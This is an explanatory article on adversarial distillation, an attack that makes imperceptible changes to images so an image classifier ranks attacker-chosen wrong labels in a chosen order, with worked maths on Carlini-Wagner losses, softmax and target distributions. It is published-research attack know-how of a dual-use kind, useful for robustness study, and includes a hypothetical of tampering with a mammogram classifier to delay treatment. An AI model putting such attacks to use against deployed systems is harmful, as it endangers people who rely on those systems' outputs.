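# Adversarial distillation as a clear-box targeted attack on neural networks

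## Targeted attacks with full access, and what distillation means

Adversarial distillation is a method for attacking image classifiers, the neural networks that sort pictures into categories. The attacker makes changes to an image that are meant to be too small for a person to notice. The network, which had put the right category first, then returns a list of wrong categories that the attacker chose, in the attacker's chosen order. Zhang and Wu (2019) introduced the method in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* and published a revised version, *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation*, in 2020.

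Adversarial distillation uses a single network with fixed weights and changes only the image. The attacker specifies the output they want and adjusts the image until the network's actual output comes close to it. The name can mislead, because in ordinary distillation one network learns to imitate another, while this method transfers nothing between networks. Whether an image computed against one network also fools a second is a separate question, with its own evidence.

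Zhang and Wu built the method from two older parts. The optimisation comes from a 2016 attack, and the loss function (the number the optimisation is meant to lower) comes from a 2015 technique for training small networks.

### Classifiers, logits and softmax

A classifier takes an image and returns a score for each of its labels. Most networks in this literature use the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A typical input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1.

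The raw scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a function named softmax turns the whole set into probabilities. With z(c) for the logit of label c,

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over all labels. Every p(c) is positive and together they add up to 1. Take a toy network with three labels, cat, dog and bird, and suppose that its logits for some photograph are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities come out at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The network's answer is "cat".

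Softmax preserves the order of the labels, so ranking them by logit or by probability gives the same result, but it changes the spacing between their scores. Once one logit is far larger than the rest, its probability is close to 1 and barely changes as the logits change further. This matters for the choice of loss below.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's access

An adversarial example is an image that a network misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from one the network classifies correctly. The difference between the two images is called the perturbation, written δ. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues framed the search for such images as the mathematical problem of finding the smallest change to a given image that makes the network assign it a chosen label.

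An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce the wrong answer that the attacker picked in advance. Targeted attacks are harder because a network with 1,000 labels has many easy ways to be wrong, such as mistaking one breed of terrier for another, and any of them is enough for an untargeted attack. Zhang and Wu's attack is a stricter kind of targeted attack, in which K chosen labels must fill the first K places in order.

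The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore reported results for three cases: an average case with a random wrong label, a best case with the easiest wrong label, and a worst case with the hardest. On ImageNet they approximated the best and worst cases by trying 100 random labels per image rather than every wrong label. Zhang and Wu kept this protocol.

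Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a clear-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, while in an opaque-box attack, the attacker can at most send in images and read the outputs. Most papers call these "white-box" and "black-box" attacks. *QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023), a successor to adversarial distillation, uses "clear-box" and "opaque-box" as neutral terms.

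Full access lets the attacker compute the gradient, which measures how much a small increase in each of the 150,528 input numbers would raise or lower some quantity that depends on the network's output. Back-propagation, which engineers also use to train networks, computes all of these values in one backward pass. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights while the images stay fixed, whereas a clear-box attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Both the 2016 attack and adversarial distillation need this gradient at every step.

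"Slightly different" needs a measure, and the usual ones are norms of the perturbation:

- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the numbers in the image.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change.

The three norms have very different scales. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible step is 1/255. If every colour value in a 224 × 224 image changes by one step, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.004, the ℓ2 norm is 1.5 and the ℓ1 norm is 590. Many papers cap the ℓ∞ norm at 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets each colour value change by at most eight steps. This cap is a convention and doesn't guarantee that people won't notice the change. Carlini and Wagner remark that no distance metric measures human perception perfectly. Adversarial distillation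 has no cap. It tries to make the ℓ2 norm as small as possible, and Zhang and Wu then report all three norms of the resulting perturbation.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

For an image x and a target label t, the attacker wants to

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to: t has the highest score for x + δ, and every number in x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

The second condition only keeps the result a valid image. The first is the difficult one. A network's output is a highly non-linear function of its input, and "t has the highest score" is either true or false, so it offers no slope to follow downhill. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a loss, a quantity that varies smoothly enough for gradient descent and is zero or less exactly when t wins. They tried seven candidates. The one that Zhang and Wu later took over is the margin loss,

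L(x + δ) = max( 0, [max over c ≠ t of z(c)] − z(t) ),

in which the logits are those for the changed image. The bracket picks out the strongest rival to the target, and the loss is the target's deficit against that rival. In the toy example with "dog" as the target, the strongest rival is "cat" with a logit of 2, "dog" has 1, and the loss is 1. As soon as "dog" draws level or leads, the loss is 0 and stays there.

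The stopping point is useful because, once the model predicts the target, the optimisation only has to shrink the perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, compares the margin loss with cross-entropy, which earlier attacks had used and which is −ln p(t) for a single target. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so raising the model's confidence in the target still lowers the loss even after the model predicts it.

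Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found a factor of three in quality between the best and the worst, which was cross-entropy. They explain the gap by the way softmax squeezes its output. Along a straight line from the clean image to the adversarial one, the target's logit rises roughly linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve, flat at the start and steep near the end. For one loss computed from probabilities, the average gradient was about one millionth near the clean image and one half near the adversarial one, so no single weighting of that loss against the size of the perturbation works at both ends of the path. A loss computed from the logits has roughly the same slope along the whole path.

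With the loss in place, the two aims go into one sum:

minimise ‖δ‖ + λ · L(x + δ), with every number in x + δ between 0 and 1.

Carlini and Wagner wrote each value of the changed image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, so the optimiser could vary w freely.

The weight λ sets how heavily the objective penalises a failed attack relative to a larger perturbation. If λ is too small, leaving the image almost unchanged minimises the objective, and the attack fails. If λ is too large, the optimiser follows whichever direction lowers the loss fastest and ends with a larger change than necessary. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with λ below 0.1. With λ above 1 it always succeeded, but the unnecessary perturbation grew with λ. The best simple rule Carlini and Wagner found was to use the smallest λ that still produces a success. They looked for it with a modified binary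 search that, in outline, lowers λ after a success and raises it after a failure.

A computing budget such as 9×30 describes this search. The first number is how many values of λ the attacker tries, and the second is how many optimisation steps each try gets. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so 9×30 means 270 steps per image and 9×1000 means 9,000. Zhang and Wu present these two as typical settings for the Carlini-Wagner attack. In their own comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 values of λ with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps per image. Paniagua and colleagues describe the nine tries as a linear search through a preset range, whereas Zhang and Wu describe a binary search. If an attack fails on an image at 9×30, it may have run out of steps and might have succeeded at 9×1000.

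All three versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack, each built for a different norm, reached their target every time on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 had classified correctly. With random targets, the average ℓ∞ norm was 0.006, or about one and a half of the 255 steps. Success rates for this family of attacks mean little without the norms, because Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however large the perturbation was, so the 100% rate alone doesn't show how visible the changes were.

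### Knowledge distillation

Distillation, the other part of Zhang and Wu's method, began as a way to save computing power. Large networks, and groups of networks whose predictions are averaged, tend to be accurate but slow. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one, which they called "cumbersome". The large network is now usually called the teacher and the small one the student. The idea existed before the name, and *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis on the subject, lists model compression and mimicking models among related ideas.

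Ordinary training uses hard labels. For a photograph of a BMW, the label "BMW" counts as 1 and every other label as 0. A teacher may also give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, and the ratio between the two carries information about which things resemble each other. Hinton and colleagues train the student on these probabilities, called soft labels. They divide all logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax, because the small probabilities would otherwise often be too close to zero to have any effect. At T = 4, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25, instead of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at T = 1. The student uses the same temperature as the teacher during training and T = 1 afterwards.

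The effect can be large. On MNIST, a big network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the big network's soft labels at temperature 20, it made only 74. In another run, Hinton and colleagues removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training set. The student at first missed many of the 3s in the test set, mostly because its bias for that label was far too low. After they corrected the bias, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s, having learned about them only through the soft labels of the other digits.

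To train a student this way one needs a measure of how far its output is from the teacher's. A standard choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same labels,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) · ln( p(c) / q(c) ),

with the sum again over all labels. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on which distribution comes first. Hinton and colleagues in fact minimise the cross-entropy with the soft labels, −Σ p(c) · ln q(c), where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. This differs from KL(p‖q) only by a term that depends on the teacher alone. Since the teacher does not change, the student that minimises one also minimises the other.

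The toy network shows how the KL divergence behaves as an attack's loss. Suppose an attacker wants the output to be 0.1 for "cat", 0.8 for "dog" and 0.1 for "bird", and finds a perturbation that swaps the logits of "cat" and "dog".

| | cat | dog | bird |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logits, clean image | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities, clean image | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Distribution the attacker wants | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
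| Logits, changed image | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probabilities, changed image | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |

For the clean image, the divergence with the network's output first is 0.665 · ln(6.65) + 0.245 · ln(0.306) + 0.090 · ln(0.90) = 1.26 − 0.29 − 0.01 = 0.96. With the attacker's distribution first, it is 0.77, so the order matters. For the changed image, the divergence with the network's output first falls to 0.09.

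Meanwhile, the margin loss has fallen from 1 to 0 because "dog" now leads, so the attack is complete by that measure. The KL divergence is still above zero, and it reaches zero only when the logit of "dog" is ln 8, or about 2.08, above each of the other two. A distribution therefore specifies not only which label should win, but also by how much it should lead and what probability every other label should have.

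The target distribution in this example was made without a second network, as it is in label smoothing, a training method that softens hard labels with a formula. Label smoothing takes a small share of the probability, often a tenth, from the correct label and spreads it evenly over all the labels. With 1,000 labels, the correct one then gets 0.9001 and each of the others 0.0001. The method is meant to curb over-confidence. A network trained on hard labels can always lower its loss by raising the correct logit further, but with these smoothed labels the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by about 9.1. Zhang and Wu describe label smoothing as simple hand-crafted knowledge and cite it, along with distillation, as a model for their own design. Their "teacher" is also a distribution that someone specifies directly, but in theirs, wrong labels chosen by the attacker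 have the highest probabilities.

### Other uses of the name

Distillation had earlier been used as a defence against adversarial examples. In defensive distillation, the teacher and student are the same size, and both train at a high temperature. Early tests suggested that this cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence at temperature 100 and found out why those attacks failed. Training at that temperature and then running the network at temperature 1 makes the logits roughly a hundred times larger. Softmax then returns almost exactly 1 for one label and 0 for the rest, and the gradient often rounds to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic, so an attack that works on probabilities often has no gradient to use. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attack on the logits avoids the rounding problem. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the logits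 succeeded on every image they tried.

Several other techniques have similar names but are not the subject here. Robust distillation is also a defence, in which a student learns from a teacher that already resists attacks. In image generation, adversarial distillation means training a fast generator to imitate a slow one, using a second network that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. In policy writing, the phrase has come to mean copying a proprietary language model by training another model on its answers. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy used it this way in a memorandum of 23 April 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), the memorandum describes campaigns by foreign entities, mainly based in China, that use proxy accounts and jailbreaks. China's Foreign Ministry called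 the claims groundless, as The New Indian Express reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. Usage varies, and a September advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), uses "malicious" distillation instead and acknowledges that distillation itself is a legitimate technique. This kind of copying is much closer to what Hinton and colleagues did than Zhang and Wu's attack is, because a second model learns from the first. It also requires only the first model's answers, not access to its weights.

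## What an ordered top-K attack must achieve

A targeted attack can put its chosen label first on every image and still leave the true label near the top of the network's ranking. Zhang and Wu checked where the true label ranked after several well-known attacks on ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The Carlini-Wagner attack with a budget of 9×1000 succeeded on every test image, but the true label was still in the top five for 87.0% of them.

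The comparison included three untargeted attacks, which use the gradient to move the image away from the true label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that changes every colour value by the same amount, up or down. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, here ten, and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds a cap on its ℓ∞ norm. MI-FGSM also takes ten steps but adds momentum, so each step keeps part of the previous direction.

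| Attack | Success (%) | Average rank of true label | True label in top 3 (%) | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini-Wagner, 9×30 | 99.9 | 20.4 | 36.9 | 50.5 | 66.3 | 90.0 | 95.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 9×1000 | 100 | 2.6 | 71.9 | 87.0 | 96.1 | 99.9 | 100 |
| FGSM | 80.7 | 44.2 | 25.5 | 37.8 | 52.8 | 81.2 | 89.2 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 100 | 306.5 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 12 | 34.7 | 43.9 |
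| MI-FGSM, 10 steps | 99.9 | 404.4 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

The averages evidently count first place as 0. If they counted it as 1, the other figures in the 9×1000 row would imply an average of at least 3.1, not 2.6. Counting from 1, the true label ranked between third and fourth on average.

This matters wherever a later system uses more than the first label. Zhang and Wu mention modules that rely on the top five predictions. *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) gives search engines, recommendation systems and commercial image-recognition services as examples. A service that lists five labels for a photograph would still include the right one most of the time.

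More computation makes the Carlini-Wagner attack weaker by this measure. At 9×30, the true label was in the top five for only 50.5% of the images. A longer search finds smaller perturbations, and the smallest perturbation that ranks the target first places it only just above the next label. That label is often the true one, which was ranked first before the attack.

PGD pushes the true label down to an average rank of 306.5, but this result isn't strictly comparable with the Carlini-Wagner attack's. PGD works directly against the true label, whereas Carlini-Wagner only has to rank its target first. PGD also changes the image much more. Zhang and Wu report norms only for targeted runs of these attacks. In those runs, with random targets, the average ℓ2 norm was about 27 times larger for PGD (14.2) than for Carlini-Wagner at 9×1000 (0.516).

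An experiment with a fixed cap on the perturbation partly separates the effect of the loss from the effect of searching for the smallest change. In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with a cap of 16/255 and 20 steps, varying only the loss. The true label's average rank was 391 with the margin loss and 753 with cross-entropy. It was 1,000, the last place on the list, with their own loss, which lowers the true label's logit and raises all the others equally. All three losses fooled the network on every image. The loss therefore matters a great deal, but even the margin loss pushed the true label down by hundreds of places when the attack did not try to keep the perturbation small. The true label probably stays near the top under Carlini-Wagner more because the attack searches for the smallest change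 than because of its loss.

### The ordered goal

Zhang and Wu's answer was to ask for more than first place. The attacker picks K different wrong labels and puts them in order: t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₖ, the K-th. The attack succeeds if t₁ has the highest score of all labels, t₂ has the highest score once t₁ is set aside, t₃ the highest once t₁ and t₂ are set aside, and so on through the list. Paniagua and colleagues write the same condition as a chain of inequalities between the logits of the changed image:

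z(t₁) > z(t₂) > … > z(tₖ), and z(tₖ) > z(c) for every label c that is not on the list.

The problem is then to minimise ‖δ‖ subject to this chain, with every number in x + δ between 0 and 1. When K = 1, this problem is the ordinary targeted attack.

The chain has K − 1 inequalities between neighbours on the list. With 1,000 labels, it has another 1,000 − K between the last target and everything else. That makes 999 whatever K is, so a longer list doesn't add conditions. It replaces loose ones with tight ones. In a top-1 attack, the 999 losing labels may stand in any order, while an ordered top-5 attack also fixes which labels come second to fifth. (QuadAttacK later writes the chain as a matrix and solves for it directly.)

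The required ranking can be odd, as in one of Paniagua and colleagues' examples, a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard. One of the networks they attacked ranks the clean image as agama, frilled lizard, shovel, reel and common iguana, in that order. The attack has to produce twenty randomly drawn labels instead, starting with sea cucumber, barrow, odometer, bloodhound and hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom).

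The number of possible goals grows very quickly. With 999 wrong labels, the attacker has 999 choices for first place, 998 for second and so on, which for K = 5 makes

999 · 998 · 997 · 996 · 995 ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁴

ordered lists. For K = 10 there are about 9.5 × 10²⁹. With a single target, a patient experimenter could try every wrong label on an image. With five, nobody can, so any success rate for ordered attacks describes a tiny sample of the possible lists.

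The attacker's ordered list of K target labels never includes the true label, so a successful attack pushes the true label out of the top K. It may still rank K + 1, so a system that uses the top six labels could still include it after an ordered top-5 attack. Zhang and Wu introduced the problem by asking how far an attack can push the true label down, but the ordered goal only requires that it fall below place K.

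### The extended Carlini-Wagner loss

As in the top-1 attack, gradient descent needs a loss that stands in for the condition. As a baseline for their own method, Zhang and Wu extended the margin loss to K targets. This is the extended C&W loss, or CW^K. In the 2020 paper it is

L(x + δ) = Σᵢ max( 0, [max over c outside Tᵢ of z(c)] − [min over c in Tᵢ of z(c)] ),

where i runs from 1 to K and Tᵢ is the set of the first i targets. Each term compares the weakest member of that set with the strongest label outside it and charges for the deficit, if there is one. For K = 1 the sum has one term, which is the original margin loss.

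The 2019 version by Zhang and Wu uses z(tᵢ) instead of the minimum, so each term includes only the i-th target rather than the weakest of the first i targets.

An invented network with four labels illustrates the two formulas. The true label is "cat", and the attacker wants "bird" ranked first and "dog" second. T₁ contains only "bird", and T₂ contains "bird" and "dog".

| Ranking | cat | dog | bird | frog | First term | Second term (2020) | Second term (2019) |
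| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat, dog, bird, frog (clean image) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| bird, cat, dog, frog | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| dog, bird, cat, frog | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bird, dog, cat, frog | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the clean image, the strongest label outside T₁ is "cat" with 4, and "bird" has 1, so the first term is 4 − 1 = 3. For the second term, "cat" is also the strongest label outside T₂. The 2020 formula subtracts the weaker of "bird" and "dog", which gives 4 − 1 = 3, while the 2019 formula subtracts "dog", which gives 4 − 3 = 1. The total loss is therefore 6 by the 2020 formula and 4 by the 2019 formula. In the second row, "bird" is first but "cat" still ranks between it and "dog", so a top-1 attack on "bird" would have finished while CW^K is still 1. The third row has the right two labels in the wrong order, so the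 loss is again 1, and it reaches zero only in the last row.

This holds in general. No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. In the 2020 formula, the i-th term is zero exactly when each of the first i targets scores at least as high as every label outside Tᵢ. If the term for i = 1 is zero, t₁ scores at least as high as every other label. If the term for i = 2 is also zero, t₂ scores at least as high as every label except possibly t₁. Continuing to tₖ gives the whole chain. Conversely, if the chain holds, tᵢ has the lowest score among the first i targets and no label outside Tᵢ scores higher, so every term is zero.

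The same argument works for the 2019 formula. Its i-th term is zero exactly when tᵢ scores at least as high as every label outside Tᵢ, and these K conditions together are again equivalent to the chain. The two formulas are therefore zero for the same set of logits.

Outside that set, the gradients of the two formulas can point in different directions. For the clean image in the table, the 2020 formula is twice the gap between "cat" and "bird", so its gradient raises "bird", lowers "cat" and doesn't affect "dog" until "bird" catches up with "dog". The 2019 formula raises both targets from the start. Zhang and Wu's results don't show whether this matters in practice. Both papers report identical success rates and norms for this loss with five random targets on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, so they probably report the same runs.

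A zero loss also allows ties, which the strict chain of inequalities in Paniagua and colleagues excludes. If "bird" and "dog" both had a logit of 4 and the others were lower, CW^K would be zero although neither label ranks above the other. Exact ties are rare in computed logits, but the loss does not push tied logits apart, so the attacker still has to check the ranking.

Paniagua and colleagues point out a more practical weakness. Suppose there are five labels, numbered 1 to 5, the target list is 2, 3, 1, and the network currently ranks the labels 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The three targets are in the right order, but label 4 ranks above all of them and label 5 ranks above label 1. The loss is the sum of label 4's leads over the three targets, because label 4 is the strongest outsider in every term. No term compares label 2 with label 3 while label 4 is ahead of both. The next step may therefore move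 label 4 below the targets but produce the ranking 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, which has the right labels in the top three in the wrong order.

### Other goals that involve several labels

Several other attacks concern the top K or groups of labels, and their success rates don't measure the same thing as an ordered attack's.

The most similar goal requires the same K labels but in any order. *TkML-AP* (Hu, Ke and colleagues, 2021) sets this goal for multi-label classifiers, which return a fixed number k of labels for photographs that have several correct ones, such as "person" and "horse". Its targeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns exactly a chosen set of k wrong labels. The loss is the sum of the k highest scores minus the sum of the chosen labels' scores, which is zero only when the chosen labels hold the top k places. In the four-label example, this loss is 3 for the clean image and 1 for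 the second row. It is 0 for the third row, where "dog" is ahead of "bird" and CW^K gave 1. With five chosen labels, any of their 120 orders would meet this goal.

Hu and colleagues also define an untargeted version, which succeeds when no correct label is left in the top k, regardless of which wrong labels appear there.

For classifiers with one correct label per image, the corresponding untargeted goal is to push that label out of the top k. This is the goal of kFool, an attack by Tursynbek and colleagues. It approximates the boundaries between the true label and the k nearest competing labels as flat surfaces, moves the image closer to all of these boundaries at once, and repeats until the true label leaves the top k. kFool's definition of success contains no chosen labels, so Hu and colleagues' classification of it as untargeted fits better than that of Paniagua and colleagues, who list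 it among unordered attacks and describe it as raising all target classes together.

The untargeted attacks that Zhang, Benz and colleagues compared also concern only the true label, and they use k only to evaluate the result. They record the true label's rank after the attack, which shows whether the attack succeeded for each value of k. They contrast this with Zhang and Wu's attack, which has to place several labels at once.

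Superclass attacks concern the meaning of the first label rather than the length of the list. In *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022) group similar labels and count an attack as successful only if the network's first label falls outside the true label's group. They argue that a car's vision system makes a trivial error if it mistakes a Persian cat for a Siamese cat, but may cause an accident if it mistakes the cat for a 120 km/h minimum-speed sign. If every group has only one label, this is the ordinary untargeted goal.

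They attacked normally trained networks with a perturbation cap of 8/255 and up to 100 steps. After ordinary untargeted attacks, the top predicted label was still in the correct group for 12.2% of the ImageNet images, where groups averaged 1.79 labels, and for 26.5% of the images in CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures with 100 labels in groups of five. Attacks designed to move the top label out of the correct group reduced both figures to zero.

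Paniagua and colleagues call the ordered top-K attack a generalisation of the superclass attack. That is true in the sense that an attacker can put a label from another group first on the list, but an ordered attack doesn't have to do so. Take a photograph of a Persian cat and the target list Siamese cat, minivan, volleyball, and treat all cats as one group. Four possible outcomes separate the definitions:

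| First four labels after the attack | Siamese cat first | Ordered top 3 | Chosen three in any order | True label outside top 3 | First label outside group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siamese cat, minivan, volleyball, Persian cat | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| minivan, Siamese cat, volleyball, Persian cat | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Siamese cat, tabby, sedan, Persian cat | yes | no | no | yes | no |
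| minivan, Persian cat, Siamese cat, volleyball | no | no | no | no | yes |

For the same list, an ordered success also meets every goal in the table except the superclass goal. Meeting any one of those goals doesn't guarantee an ordered success.

Paniagua and colleagues argue that the order can be useful to an attacker, because a plausible ranking attracts less suspicion. Their example is an imaginary tool that sorts mammograms into seven levels of cancer risk. An attacker who wants to delay a patient's treatment changes a rating of "Very High" so that the top three labels are Moderate, Low, Minimal, which looks like an ordinary low-risk result. They say an unordered attack might produce Low, Very High, Minimal, and a doctor would notice the jump. But "Very High" was not one of the three chosen labels, so this outcome would be a failed attack under Hu and colleagues' definition. A second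 example, about traffic lights, has the same flaw. A fair comparison would use the same three labels in another order, such as Minimal, Moderate, Low. That ranking is also odd for a scale of risk, but less so than one with "Very High" in the middle.

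## The target distribution that serves as teacher

At any step of the optimisation, the extended Carlini-Wagner loss depends on only a few of the 1,000 logits, those of the weakest targets and their strongest rivals. Zhang and Wu's own method uses all 1,000. They start from Hinton and colleagues' view that a trained network's knowledge lies in the full set of probabilities it returns, including the small ones. They reason that an attacker can write down the full set of probabilities they want the network to return, with the chosen labels at the top in the chosen order, and then fit the image to this "adversarial distribution".

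### Teacher and student

The adversarial distribution replaces the teacher network, and Zhang and Wu call their target distributions "teachers". The attacker computes the distribution from a formula before the optimisation starts, without using a second network.

Zhang and Wu don't say what the student is in the attack. The perturbation fits the role best because it is the only thing that changes. The attacked network, whose weights are fixed, is neither teacher nor student.

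Adversarial distillation and ordinary distillation both use a loss that measures the distance between two distributions, but they differ in other ways. A student network trains on many images and can then classify new ones, whereas an attacker has to compute a new perturbation for each image and target list. A teacher network's soft labels also depend on what each image shows. Zhang and Wu's formula uses neither the image nor its true label, so two very different images with the same target list get the same adversarial distribution.

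### The construction

A distribution is suitable if its probabilities satisfy the chain of inequalities that defines an ordered attack. Infinitely many distributions meet this condition. Zhang and Wu offer one simple recipe and call it preliminary. They first write down a logit for every label. The i-th target gets

z(tᵢ) = Z − (i − 1) · γ,

and every label l that is not on the list gets

z(l) = α · (1/K) · [s(t₁, l) + … + s(tₖ, l)] + ε.

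Softmax then turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities. Z is the logit of the first target, and γ is the step from each target's logit to the next. The bracket sums label l's similarity to each of the K targets, and dividing by K gives the average. The weight α scales that average, and ε is a tiny constant. In the experiments, Z is 10, γ is 0.3, α is 1 and ε is 0.00001.

The similarity s(a, b) comes from the names of the labels. GloVe is a published collection of word vectors, lists of numbers computed from how often words occur near each other in a large body of text. Words used in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two labels is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. (Zhang and Wu call this the "cosine distance", a name that usually means one minus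 the cosine, but they use it as a similarity.)

Adding the same number to all logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter, and the network can match the target distribution without producing a logit of Z = 10. The recipe sets a difference of 10 between the first target and a label with no similarity to the targets, and a difference of 0.3 between neighbouring targets. Each target therefore gets exp(−0.3), or about 74%, of the probability of the one before it.

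In an example from Paniagua and colleagues with K = 5, the photograph shows a Weimaraner (a breed of dog), and the randomly drawn targets are table lamp, langur (a monkey), wig, hip (the fruit of a rose) and piggy bank. The table sets all similarities to zero and leaves out ε, which is too small to matter.

| Label | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| table lamp | 10.0 | 22,026 | 0.329 |
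| langur | 9.7 | 16,318 | 0.243 |
| wig | 9.4 | 12,088 | 0.180 |
| hip | 9.1 | 8,955 | 0.134 |
| piggy bank | 8.8 | 6,634 | 0.099 |
| Weimaraner (true label) | 0 | 1 | 0.000015 |
| the other 994 labels together | 0 each | 994 | 0.015 |

The exponentials add up to about 67,017, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. The five targets share 98.5% of the probability, and the other 995 labels share the remaining 1.5%.

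With a single target and similarities of zero, the recipe reduces to label smoothing with a wrong label in place of the correct one. The target gets a probability of 0.957 and each of the other 999 labels gets 0.000043, the same values as label smoothing with a share of 4.3%.

### Where the true label ends up

The true label's logit is computed with the same formula as that of every other label not on the list. In the table, it has a probability of 0.000015, the same as 994 other labels, so the distribution does not determine its exact rank below fifth place.

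When the similarities are used, the true label's rank depends on how similar its name is to the names of the targets. If the five targets for the Weimaraner photograph were other dog breeds, "Weimaraner" would probably have one of the highest average similarities of the remaining labels, and it would rank at or near sixth in the adversarial distribution. If the targets were table lamps and wigs, it would probably rank much lower.

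The true label's probability is tiny in either case. An average similarity can't exceed 1, so neither can the true label's logit (ignoring ε), while the fifth target's logit is 8.8. The fifth target is therefore at least exp(7.8), or about 2,400, times as probable as the true label, whereas the extended Carlini-Wagner loss doesn't specify a gap between them.

Zhang and Wu write that an advantage of specifying a full distribution is explicit control over where the true label goes. An attacker could use it that way, such as by giving the true label a logit of −5, but the published method doesn't. The model's output on the finished image may also be far from the target distribution, because the optimisation must also keep the perturbation small. In both versions of their paper, Zhang and Wu report the true label's rank after the older attacks but not after adversarial distillation.

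### How long the list can be

Each further target has a logit 0.3 lower than the one before, so a long list eventually comes down to the level of the labels outside it. To prevent this, Zhang and Wu require α to be smaller than the logit of the last target:

α < Z − (K − 1) · γ.

With their settings this is 1 < 10 − 0.3 · (K − 1), so the list can have at most 30 targets. At K = 31 the last target's logit is 1, which equals α. This limit follows from the published settings, but Zhang and Wu do not report it.

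The requirement is slightly stricter than necessary because it covers the case of a label whose average similarity to all the targets is 1, which real label names won't reach. If all similarities are zero, the order holds up to K = 34, where the last target has a logit of 0.1. At K = 35, the last target's logit is −0.2, which is below that of every label not on the list. An attacker who needs a longer list can take smaller steps. With γ = 0.1 and the other settings unchanged, lists of up to 90 targets meet the requirement.

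The next table gives the probabilities for several list lengths, again with all similarities at zero.

| K | First target | Last target | Each label off the list | All labels off the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.000043 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.415 | 0.000025 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.329 | 0.099 | 0.000015 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.269 | 0.018 | 0.000012 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.257 | 0.0009 | 0.000012 | 0.011 |
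| 30 | 0.256 | 0.00004 | 0.000012 | 0.011 |

The first target's share hardly changes beyond K = 10 because the later targets add little to the sum. At K = 20, the nineteenth target has a probability of 0.0012 and the twentieth 0.0009, so their order depends on a difference of 0.0003.

Zhang and Wu report that the attack largely stops working at K = 20. The recipe still puts every label in the right place at that length, so the limit of 30 doesn't explain the failure. The tiny probabilities at the end of the list may contribute to it, but Zhang and Wu did not test this.

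### Would a real network's output make it distillation?

An attacker who wants "table lamp" in first place could take the target distribution from a trained network instead of a formula. They would show that network a photograph of a table lamp, record all 1,000 probabilities, and change the dog photograph until the network under attack returns the same numbers. The target distribution would then be a soft label in the sense Hinton and colleagues use for distillation, because a trained network produced it.

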